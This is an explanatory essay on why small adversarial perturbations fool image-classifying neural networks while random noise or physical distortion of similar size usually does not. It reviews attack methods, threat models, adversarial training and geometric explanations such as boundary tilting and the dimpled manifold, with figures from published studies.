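# Why small perturbations fool neural networks, and whether noise or physical distortion undoes them

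## Adversarial perturbations, random noise and physical distortions

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model, chosen to make the model give a wrong answer. An input that the model misclassifies because of such a change is called an adversarial example. The effect is most striking in image classifiers, neural networks that assign a photograph to one category on a fixed list, because the change can be too faint for a person to see. Random noise of the same strength, or several times stronger, usually doesn't change the network's answer. Researchers first demonstrated adversarial examples on deep networks in 2013 and still disagree about their cause. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, cite this vulnerability as a sharp difference between networks and people, even though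 networks now match or beat human accuracy on standard tests.

Physical distortion might undo an adversarial perturbation. A printer, a lens and a camera sensor alter every pixel of a picture, which would presumably scramble a pattern only a few grey levels deep. If so, an engineer could protect a network by adding noise on purpose. Whether this works depends on what "small" means, who chooses the perturbation, and how much that person knows about the network.

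### Images, scores and gradients

*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses a photograph of a washing machine, which belongs to the category "washer" in the standard list. A computer stores such a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, the photograph consists of 150,528 numbers. Written in a row, they form a vector x, a point in a space whose dimension, called the input dimension d, is 150,528. Researchers often divide the values by 255 so that each lies between 0 and 1. Most experiments use one of three collections of images: MNIST (handwritten digits in grey, d = 784), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes, d = 3,072) and ImageNet (ordinary photographs in a thousand classes).

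A classifier is a function that takes x and returns one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score, and a standard last step turns the scores into probabilities. The decision boundary between "washer" and "toaster" is the set of images on which those two classes tie for the highest score. It is a surface in the 150,528-dimensional space. The distance from a photograph to the nearest decision boundary is the size of the smallest change that alters the answer.

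Training needs a measure of error, the loss L(x, y), where x is the input and y is the true class. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. During training, an algorithm computes how the loss changes with each of the network's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with the input. This is the gradient of the loss with respect to x, written ∇ₓL. It contains one number for every pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The method used to compute gradients in training can compute all 150,528 numbers in a single backward pass.

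### What counts as small

A perturbation δ is a list of d numbers, and there are several ways to measure its size. The three common ones, called norms, can give very different results, as two changes to a 224 by 224 colour image show (values on the scale from 0 to 1).

| Norm | Definition | Every value shifted by 8 levels out of 255 | One value moved from 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum change (ℓ∞) | the largest single change | 0.031 | 1 |
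| Euclidean (ℓ2) | square root of the sum of squared changes | 12.2 | 1 |
| Sum of changes (ℓ1) | sum of the absolute changes | 4,722 | 1 |

The faint overall shift is about thirty times smaller than the single altered value by the first measure, but twelve times larger by the second. The choice of norm also affects what an attack looks like. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks as a slight blur over all the pixels, and ℓ1 attacks as a scatter of heavily changed pixels, like salt and pepper.

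The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation that an experiment allows, in a stated norm. Most work on images measures a perturbation by its largest change to any color value, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. If a pixel has red at 120, green at 60 and blue at 200, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 52 to 68 and blue from 192 to 208. The attacker can change every other pixel independently within the same budget, with no separate limit on the total change.

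Real attackers don't have to stay within such a budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) concedes that the setting is "highly limited" but defends it because it is precise enough to test, and because a model that fails within such a small region will almost certainly fail against less constrained attackers too. However, a good score inside the budget is weak evidence of safety outside it.

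### The discovery

Two groups discovered the effect by different routes. The earlier work began with spam filters. According to Biggio and Roli, researchers showed from 2004 onwards that a spammer could get past a simple linear filter by altering a few words, and many then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) showed that nonlinear classifiers could be fooled too, by following the gradient of the classifier's own score. They attacked support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) and small neural networks, mostly on the task of spotting malicious PDF files. They also altered an image of a "3" so that a linear classifier read it as a "7", though it barely resembled one. The changes to its 784 pixels were limited to a total of 5,000 grey levels,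 or 2.5% of the pixels' combined range.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to see what deep networks had learned and did not have an attacker in mind. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected visible alterations to the object or its background. The changes they found were nearly invisible. They made AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich", with a typical change per pixel value of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two grey levels. They also coined the term "adversarial examples".

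Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest successful change, which tends to leave the image just across the decision boundary. Biggio and colleagues warned that a defender can thwart such an attack by moving the threshold slightly, so they used the full change allowed to make the classifier as confident as possible in its error. A defence that corrects the first kind of adversarial example may therefore not correct the second.

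### One step or many

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single formula, the gradient-sign attack:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves each pixel value by ε in the direction that would raise the loss. If the loss were exactly linear around x, no other perturbation within the same maximum change could raise it more. The three authors took the formula's success as support for their view that near-linearity makes networks vulnerable to small perturbations. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces their best-known picture, a panda that the network classifies as a gibbon. There ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.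 To aim for a particular wrong class, the attacker replaces y with that class and subtracts the perturbation instead of adding it.

Kurakin and colleagues turned the single step into a series of small ones:

x₀ = x,  xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₙ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps each pixel value within ε of the original. With α set to one grey level and ε to eight, the attack took ten steps. Projected gradient descent, a closely related method that starts from a random point within ε of the original, has since become the standard attack.

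The one-step attack computes the gradient once, at the clean image, and changes every value by the full amount allowed, so its perturbation is coarse. The iterative attack recomputes the gradient after each step and can reverse a change that has stopped helping, so many values end up short of the limit and the pattern fits the network closely. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Kurakin and colleagues found that the one-step attack halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 network even with a limit of 2 grey levels, but that raising the limit to as much as 32 reduced accuracy little further. An iterative attack aimed at the least likely class fooled the network on most images at small limits. The closer fit is an advantage as long as the pixels reach the network unchanged, which a camera does not guarantee.

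### What the attacker knows

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, may change and knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. In the black-box setting, the attacker has no such access but can often submit images and see the outputs. An attacker without gradients can train a substitute network and attack that, hoping the perturbation also fools the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations made for one small digit network fooled a second network with a different architecture 26.2% of the time, and a network trained on entirely different images 5.9% of the time, compared with an ordinary error rate near 2%.

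An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it faces. Such attacks have broken most proposed defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, although the inventors had already tested nearly all of them against attacks they considered adaptive. For a defence built on noise, Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep secret only the particular values it will draw next, and the attacker knows the distribution they come from. Results from different threat models cannot be compared. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, likewise notes that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model.

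### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, while clean accuracy is measured without an attack. The definition specifies the attack because a stronger one can only lower the figure. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested one CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255 and measured a robust accuracy of 56.1% under the one-step attack and 45.8% under twenty steps of the iterative attack.

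That network was a product of adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated against the network as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote the idea as a contest between two optimisations:

minimise over the weights θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that adversarial training on MNIST cut the error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained the same kind of network on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and its error rate under the same attack was still 86.2%.

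Models have become more robust since then, but they are less accurate on clean images than ordinarily trained networks. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the most robust ImageNet model on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, reaches 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 78.80% clean accuracy. On average, the leaderboard's thirty robust ImageNet models score 8.5 points lower on clean accuracy than ordinarily trained networks of matching design. Robust models also label some images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues synthesised images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed and asked sixty people to label them. Seventeen other robust models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while the participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

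### Three ways to change one photograph

Suppose the photograph of the washing machine changes in one of three ways. In the first, an attacker computes a gradient-sign perturbation and adds it to the photograph. This is an attempt at the worst-case change, the pattern within the budget that most worsens this network's performance on this picture. Kurakin and colleagues did this, and the network misclassified the washer at every budget they tried.

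Random noise instead adds to each pixel value a number drawn at random, typically from a Gaussian distribution. It can look much like an adversarial perturbation, a faint grain over the picture, but it is generated without using the network. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two at nearly equal sizes on images of digits. Adversarial perturbations averaging 0.062 per pixel produced 100% error, while Gaussian noise of 0.06 produced 2.2%, hardly more than the network's error on clean digits. Even a large number of random trials reveals little about the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

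Printing a photograph and taking a picture of the print also distorts the image. Kurakin and colleagues did this with an office printer and a mobile phone under normal indoor lighting. Nobody chooses this distortion to fool the network, but it is more structured than random noise. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, a dim room darkens the whole image, and the same printer and lens will repeat much of the effect next time. The distortion can also be large. Darkening the picture by a tenth lowers a pixel value of 200 to 180, more than twice the change that a budget of 8/255 permits, yet a phone app still recognised the printed washer.

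A network's tolerance of random noise or camera distortion does not imply that either will protect it from adversarial examples. Tolerance concerns distortion added to a clean image, while protection concerns distortion added to an image that already carries an adversarial perturbation. The usual measure of protection is the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial examples that the network classifies correctly again after the distortion. The two questions are therefore why worst-case perturbations fool a network when random changes of the same size or larger have so little effect, and whether adding random noise or physical distortion to an adversarial image restores the correct classification.

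## Why a tiny chosen change succeeds where larger random noise fails

A classifier's score depends on a very large number of pixel values. An attacker can choose the change to each value so that all the changes push the score in the same direction. With random noise, some changes raise the score and others lower it, so most of the effect cancels. If the decision boundary is nearly flat around the image, fairly simple geometry gives how much more effective the chosen change is.

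### Small changes that add up

The simplest classifier to analyse is a linear one, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

It answers with one class if the score is above a threshold and with the other class if it is below. Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every term then contributes in the same direction:

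change in score = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. If the weights have an average magnitude of m, the score moves by εmd, so the shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than ε. They call the effect a sort of "accidental steganography" because the classifier responds to a faint signal that lines up with its weights, even when the picture contains much stronger signals.

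If a coin toss decides each sign instead, the average change in the score is zero, and its typical size is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This equals εm√d if all the weights have magnitude m. The chosen signs then have √d times the effect of random ones, although both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount. If the weights differ in magnitude, the ratio is somewhat smaller. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √d is about 388. To match an attacker who changes each value by one grey level, random signs would need steps of about 388 grey levels, which is more than the full pixel range of 255.

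Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it made errors on 1.6% of clean images. Adversarial perturbations with ε at 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised its error rate to 99%. A change of that size would be obvious in a photograph, but MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that modern ones are linear enough that an attack designed for a linear model also works on them. They point out that engineers build networks from components that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. One common component, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

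Besides the success of the gradient-sign attack itself, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" offers evidence from three experiments on MNIST. The first moved one digit steadily along an attack direction. The network's class scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε, so adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than tiny pockets. The second attacked a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked images, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for an ordinary deep network. The third gave the deep network's adversarial examples to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time.

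This is decent evidence that near-linearity matters, though digits are an easy case and the three authors concede that their hypothesis doesn't explain every mistake. Vulnerability also isn't inevitable. A network with enough hidden units can represent almost any function, including one that stays constant around each training image, but ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn such a function.

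### The square root of the dimension

The same gap can be measured as distance. A linear classifier's decision boundary is flat, so the shortest path from an input to the boundary, of Euclidean length r, is perpendicular to it. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is almost parallel to the boundary. Only about 1/√d of a random perturbation's length lies along the perpendicular, so the perturbation must be roughly √d times as long as r to cross the boundary.

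*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proved that linear classifiers with many input dimensions tolerate random noise much larger than the smallest perturbation that can fool them. If the noise may change the answer at most 1% of the time, its maximum length is between about 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the average length of that smallest perturbation, where d is the number of input dimensions. In a toy problem with 2,500 pixels, the classifier tolerated random noise at least 15 times as long as the adversarial perturbation that fooled it.

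Suppose a 224 by 224 colour photograph, with pixel values between 0 and 1, lies at a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from a flat decision boundary. An attacker who spreads a change of that length evenly over all 150,528 values alters each by about 0.0013, a third of one grey level. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value, or about 25 grey levels, is clearly visible. Its total length is close to 0.1 × √150,528, or 39, which is 78 times the length of the attacker's change.

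Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can push the image across it. That part is a Gaussian number with a standard deviation of 0.1, however many pixels the image has. It would have to exceed 0.5, or five standard deviations, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. Nearly all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary and doesn't affect the answer.

Random noise is more likely to cross the boundary as it gets stronger. The probability is about 0.6% for noise of 0.2 per value and about 16% for noise of 0.5 per value. Noise of 0.5 per value has a length of about 194, which is √d times the distance to the boundary. At that strength, a person would also struggle to make out the photograph.

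### Curved boundaries and partly random attacks

A deep network's boundary can be curved, and *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) works out how curved it can be while the √d relation still holds. At each point on the boundary between two classes, the paper considers the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and uses the smaller of the two radii. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. A flat boundary has room for balls of any size, so its curvature is zero.

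They also studied what lies between random noise and a full attack. In this semi-random case, the attacker may search for the worst perturbation, but only among combinations of m randomly drawn patterns. With m = 1 the direction is random and the attacker controls only the distance. With m = d the attacker has complete freedom. The shortest perturbation that changes the answer then has a length of about

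√(d/m) × r

provided that the boundary satisfies

κr ≤ (0.2/ζ) × (m/d)

Here ζ is a constant that is at least 1, and close to 1 once m reaches a few hundred. Under this condition, the true length is, with high probability, between 0.875 and 1.45 times the estimate, though the range is somewhat wider when m is small. The condition applies separately to the boundary between each pair of classes, because the corners where several classes meet are sharp even for a linear classifier.

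If m is a thousandth of d, the condition requires every ball to have a radius at least 5,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary. For purely random noise on a 224 by 224 image, the factor is above 750,000, so the proof covers only boundaries that are practically flat. A boundary that doesn't meet the condition may still obey the relation, but only measurement can show that it does.

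Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four combinations of network and dataset, using 1,000 images for each. They searched for the smallest successful perturbation in a random subspace and divided its length by the predicted length, so a ratio of 1.00 means perfect agreement. When the subspace had a quarter of the full dimension, the average ratios were 1.00 or 1.01. When it had a hundredth, they were 1.05 for a small network on MNIST, 1.10 for the same design on CIFAR-10, and 1.04 for two larger networks on ImageNet. They also plotted two-dimensional slices through the space around randomly chosen images, where the boundaries looked almost straight except at corners. The curvature they estimated from one slice met the condition for a subspace dimension m as small as a thousandth of the full dimension d. The measured lengths are better evidence, because a two-dimensional slice can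 easily miss bending in other directions, but they only go down to a hundredth of the full dimension, which is still far from pure noise.

The semi-random result also means that an attacker can succeed with very little control over the perturbation. An attacker who controls a hundredth of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times the worst-case length. In the example above, that is a length of 5, compared with about 194 for a typical random direction. The three authors built a perturbation entirely from copies of "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various positions and sizes. The altered picture looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it "pineapple".

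Random noise can be smaller and still fool a network if it is confined to directions in which the network is already vulnerable. In CIFAR-10 experiments, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measured the distance to the boundary along random directions inside subspaces built from adversarial perturbations. This distance rose steadily as the subspace gained dimensions, but less than proportionally.

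### Two thousand random tries per image

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, put a number on how little random testing reveals about the worst case. Take an image at distance r from a locally flat boundary, and draw perturbations uniformly from a ball of radius R around it, with R at least as large as r. Then

probability of a changed answer ≤ ½ (1 − r²/R²)^(d/2)

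The term in brackets is slightly below 1, and the exponent makes the result tiny when d is large. For the photograph at distance 0.5 and noise of length 39, the bound is about 2 in a million, which agrees with the calculation above. If the noise is only ten times as long as the worst-case perturbation, the bound for the same image is below 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

Their experiments compared the two kinds of change on each image. They computed the gradient once, moved along it in small steps until the network's answer changed, and recorded the distance moved. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations, drawn from balls whose radius was a fixed multiple of that distance, and counted the image as flipped if any of them changed the answer.

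| Test images | Input dimension | Attack succeeded | Flipped at 2 times the length | At 5 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

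The random-noise percentages are shares of the images on which the attack had succeeded. The first three rows come from networks that separate only two classes, and each figure in them is the median over several pairs. Sutton and colleagues tested ResNet50 and VGG19, standard networks for the full thousand ImageNet classes, on 20,480 images.

The contrast on ImageNet is stark, but the flip rates for random perturbations at ten times the length are higher than the theorem predicts. On CIFAR-10, if the boundary were flat and exactly at the recorded distance, 2,000 of these perturbations together would have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of flipping an image. In the experiment, 41% of the images flipped. A likely reason is that the one-step attack does not find the shortest route, so the recorded length is only an upper limit on the true distance. If the boundary were at about 60% of that length,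 this many flips would be unsurprising, and the table would understate the advantage of the best possible attack. A boundary that curves towards the image could also produce extra flips, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

A small margin between classes can hide a classifier's weakness from random testing while leaving it easy for an attacker to exploit. Sutton and colleagues analysed two artificial classes shaped like half-balls, with their flat faces towards each other and the boundary midway between them. If there is a gap between the faces, the chance that random noise of a fixed length changes an answer shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. If the faces touch, typical points lie very close to the boundary, and noise keeps changing a steady share of answers. They are therefore pessimistic about training with noise and about certifying a network by sampling noise.

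A model can also become tolerant of random noise with little extra error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) finds that, for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, the extra error a model must accept to withstand all but a small fraction of perturbations vanishes as the dimension grows, while the extra error required to withstand every perturbation does not. Training may well produce tolerance of most perturbations without anyone having aimed for it.

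### Reading the distance from errors in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, dispute the idea that networks handle noise well in the first place. Networks do make mistakes on noisy images, and more of them than people do. For a flat boundary, the error rate in noise even determines how close the boundary is. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per value causes errors on a share μ of noisy copies, then

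r = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. For μ = 1%, that point is −2.33. A 1% error rate at σ = 0.1 therefore puts the boundary at a distance of 0.23. On CIFAR-10, noise of that strength has a length of about 5.5, so a network that correctly classifies 99 out of 100 noisy copies still has an error more than 20 times closer than the typical noisy copy. Both facts describe the same flat boundary.

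Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, including some trained on noisy images and one trained adversarially. For each test image, they found the noise strength that produced a 1% error rate, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with boundaries somewhat farther away than its errors in noise implied. The formula can be inaccurate for a single image. For one photograph of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies as "miniature poodle", which implies an error at distance 0.246. An attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189, and an attack free to choose any wrong class found one at 0.024.

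They also have an argument that does not require a flat boundary. The isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about Gaussian distributions, states that among all error regions with the same error rate μ, a region with a flat edge lies furthest from the typical noisy copy. So for any network, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This guarantee does not cover the clean photograph, where an attacker usually starts, so the flat-boundary measurements are still necessary. The networks they tested came close to the theorem's limit, meaning that their boundaries could hardly have been further away given their error rates in noise.

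Failed defences also support the link between resistance to small perturbations and accuracy in noise. Ford and colleagues tested several published methods that had appeared to protect ImageNet networks until stronger attacks broke them, and none had improved accuracy in Gaussian noise either. An adversarially trained MNIST network is a clear exception. It resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but was no better in noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to a boundary that is far from flat.

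Their findings seem to conflict with those of Sutton and colleagues, who could barely make ImageNet networks fail with random noise. The difference comes mostly from the strength of the noise. With a flat boundary, noise causes 1% errors when its length is √d/2.33 times the distance to the boundary. That is 24 times on CIFAR-10 and 167 times on a 224 by 224 image, whereas Sutton and colleagues stopped at ten times. Their bound shrinks as the dimension grows because it holds the length of the noise fixed. They acknowledge that if the noise per pixel is fixed instead, its length grows with √d and the error rate need not shrink. Random tests can therefore reveal a nearby boundary, but only if the noise is strong enough to cause measurable errors and the tester converts the error rate into a distance. An accuracy of 99% in noise does not by itself show that the network is safe.

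### The distance itself

High dimension explains why random noise misses a nearby boundary, but not why the boundary is nearby. The √d relation is a ratio between two lengths, so it would also hold for a network that nobody could fool invisibly. If the boundary in the worked example were at 50 instead of 0.5, random noise would still have to be about 388 times as long as the worst-case perturbation, but the attacker would have to change each value by about 33 grey levels, which anyone would notice.

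If errors in noise account for adversarial examples, as Ford and colleagues suggest, we still need to explain why a network errs on noisy pictures that people read easily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, considers whether high-dimensional geometry alone explains adversarial examples in practice and concludes "likely not by itself".

The 2015 analysis by Fawzi and colleagues gives a small example of what else might matter. Each image has four pixels and shows either a vertical or a horizontal line. Images with a vertical line are also slightly brighter, by 0.05 per pixel, and those with a horizontal line are darker by the same amount. A linear classifier can label every image correctly by adding up the pixels, but a perturbation of length 0.1 reverses its answer. A quadratic classifier that compares pairs of pixels can detect the direction of the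 line. It also labels every image correctly, but fooling it takes a perturbation of length about 0.71, which visibly alters the line.

Fawzi and colleagues found a similar pattern with real digits. A linear classifier separated 4s from 5s fairly well, yet a typical image was about ten times closer to the classifier's boundary than to the nearest image of the other digit. More flexible classifiers were more accurate and harder to fool. They concluded that vulnerable classifiers are not flexible enough for their task. Deep networks don't fit this explanation easily, because they are flexible enough to represent a robust solution, but ordinary training still leaves their boundary a fraction of a grey level away from the images.

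## Why decision boundaries lie so close to ordinary images

Proposed explanations for why decision boundaries lie so close to ordinary images include the geometry of high-dimensional space, which engineers cannot change, and the way networks learn, which they may be able to change.

### Rare pockets of error

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" in the space of images, which they compared to the rational numbers. In their account, the pockets are so improbable that test images almost never land in one, but so densely spread that every image is close to one. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) turns the comparison into a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative, and gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is irrational with probability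 1, so random tests never reveal the errors, even though there is one arbitrarily close to every number.

Nobody has explained why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues suggested the nonlinearity of deep networks as the cause, but their own experiments count against this. They also attacked a linear digit classifier, whose flat boundaries cannot form pockets. Changes averaging 0.062 per pixel value were enough to fool it on every training image, and fooling two small deep networks took similar changes, averaging 0.058 and 0.065.

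More usefully, they calculated the most that each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. These upper limits range from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and multiplying the limits of all eight layers gives nearly 800,000. Actual perturbations may not grow that much. Small limits would guarantee safety, but ordinary training doesn't enforce them.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin also reject the explanation that many small changes add up in high dimensions. In a linear classifier, the shift an attacker can cause and the score of the clean image both grow with the number of pixels, so their ratio stays the same. To test this, they enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling the classifiers on 99% of digits took perturbations of Euclidean length 4.6 at the smaller size and 31 at the larger,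 a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

They also built a problem in which a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight every pixel in the right half equally. The smallest change that brings an image to the decision boundary turns the right half grey, and a person would also find that image ambiguous.

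On their account, the distance depends on the angle of the boundary. Photographs vary a great deal along some directions of pixel space and hardly at all along others. Suppose two classes differ along one direction, with a typical image at distance 1 from the midpoint between them, and the images barely vary along a second direction. A boundary through the midpoint at right angles to the first direction is at distance 1 from the typical image. If the boundary tilts by an angle θ towards the second direction, the distance shrinks to cos θ, but few images change sides because they vary so little along the second direction.

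Tanay and Griffin calculate an example in which the variance along the second direction is a millionth of the variance along the first. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of images, but reduces the typical distance from an image to the boundary from 0.99 to 0.16. If the images do not vary in the second direction, this distance can approach zero without changing any labels.

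A classifier may tilt in this way because it overfits, meaning that it fits accidents of the training set that don't recur in new data. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the half-noise images with pure noise, so that no rule could reliably label the replacements. With regularisation, a penalty on large weights, the classifier misclassified some training images and tilted by about 3°. Without it, the classifier fitted every training image, tilted by 87°, and became vulnerable to a faint, meaningless grain. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty increased the tilt from 4° to 83°, and the error rate on new digits was lowest at an intermediate tilt. In the popular account *Adversarial Examples, Explained*, Tanay calls adversarial examples "a non-obvious symptom of overfitting".

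This explanation works well for linear classifiers, but its extension to deep networks is a conjecture. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) adds the conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt. Even so, two findings fit poorly with overfitting as an explanation.

Perturbations computed for one deep network can fool another trained on different images, which would be unexpected if deep networks, too, were vulnerable simply because they overfit. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged such perturbations to 0.1 per pixel, they fooled a digit network trained on separate images 43% of the time, compared with under 3% for Gaussian noise of the same size. A strong tilt can also accompany good generalisation. Tanay and Griffin themselves found that rescaling the digits before training gave linear classifiers a tilt of 86° or more and slightly better accuracy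 on new digits.

### The dimpled manifold

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) observe that natural images lie on or near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space around it. Training tests the decision boundary only on that surface. They argue that the boundary settles almost flat against the surface, bending slightly to pass below the cat images and above the dog images, rather than cutting through it between the two groups as one might expect.

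On this account, training moves the boundary in two phases. In the first, each misclassified image pulls the nearby boundary towards itself, so the boundary quickly moves close to the image surface. In the second, slower phase, training pushes shallow dimples into the boundary until most images are on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough for confident answers because the score changes steeply at right angles to the surface. This steepness also lets an attacker cross the boundary with a tiny step off the surface, to an image that looks like a cat but that the network labels as a dog.

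Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in networks with two or three inputs. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. But this distance was already small before training began, so the clinging phase explains less of the boundary's closeness to the images.

Their main experiment on real images used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, to approximate the image surface. Attacks that had to stay on this surface needed perturbations several times as long as ordinary attacks did, and the changes were more meaningful to a person, such as adding a circle at the top of a 7 to make a 9. Attacks that had to leave the surface needed perturbations only 1% to 3% longer than ordinary ones.

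This support is weaker than it looks. If the network had no preference for directions off the surface and the boundary were nearly flat, the semi-random result of Fawzi and colleagues would apply, and an attack confined to k of n dimensions would still have to be about √(n/k) times as long as an unrestricted one.

| Images | Pixel values (n) | Dimensions of the approximate surface (k) | Measured increase in length | Increase expected for a random direction |
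|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

The measured increase exceeds the random one only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. Most directions lead off a low-dimensional surface, so an attack usually will too, whether or not the decision boundary stays close to that surface. The experiment is compatible with the dimpled manifold model but does little to favor it over other explanations.

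The account also has to allow for adversarial examples that stay on the image surface. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which researchers found such examples and regarded them as ordinary generalisation errors. Shamir and colleagues leave open why perturbations transfer between networks, though they hope the common shape of the image surface will explain it.

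### Classes that fill the space

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, a more recent geometric account, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate the dimension of the region of images to which a network gives a class more than 90% probability. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the region has about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural images of a class have roughly 10 to 20, depending on the method. The researchers argue that if the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, any photograph of a dog must be close to it.

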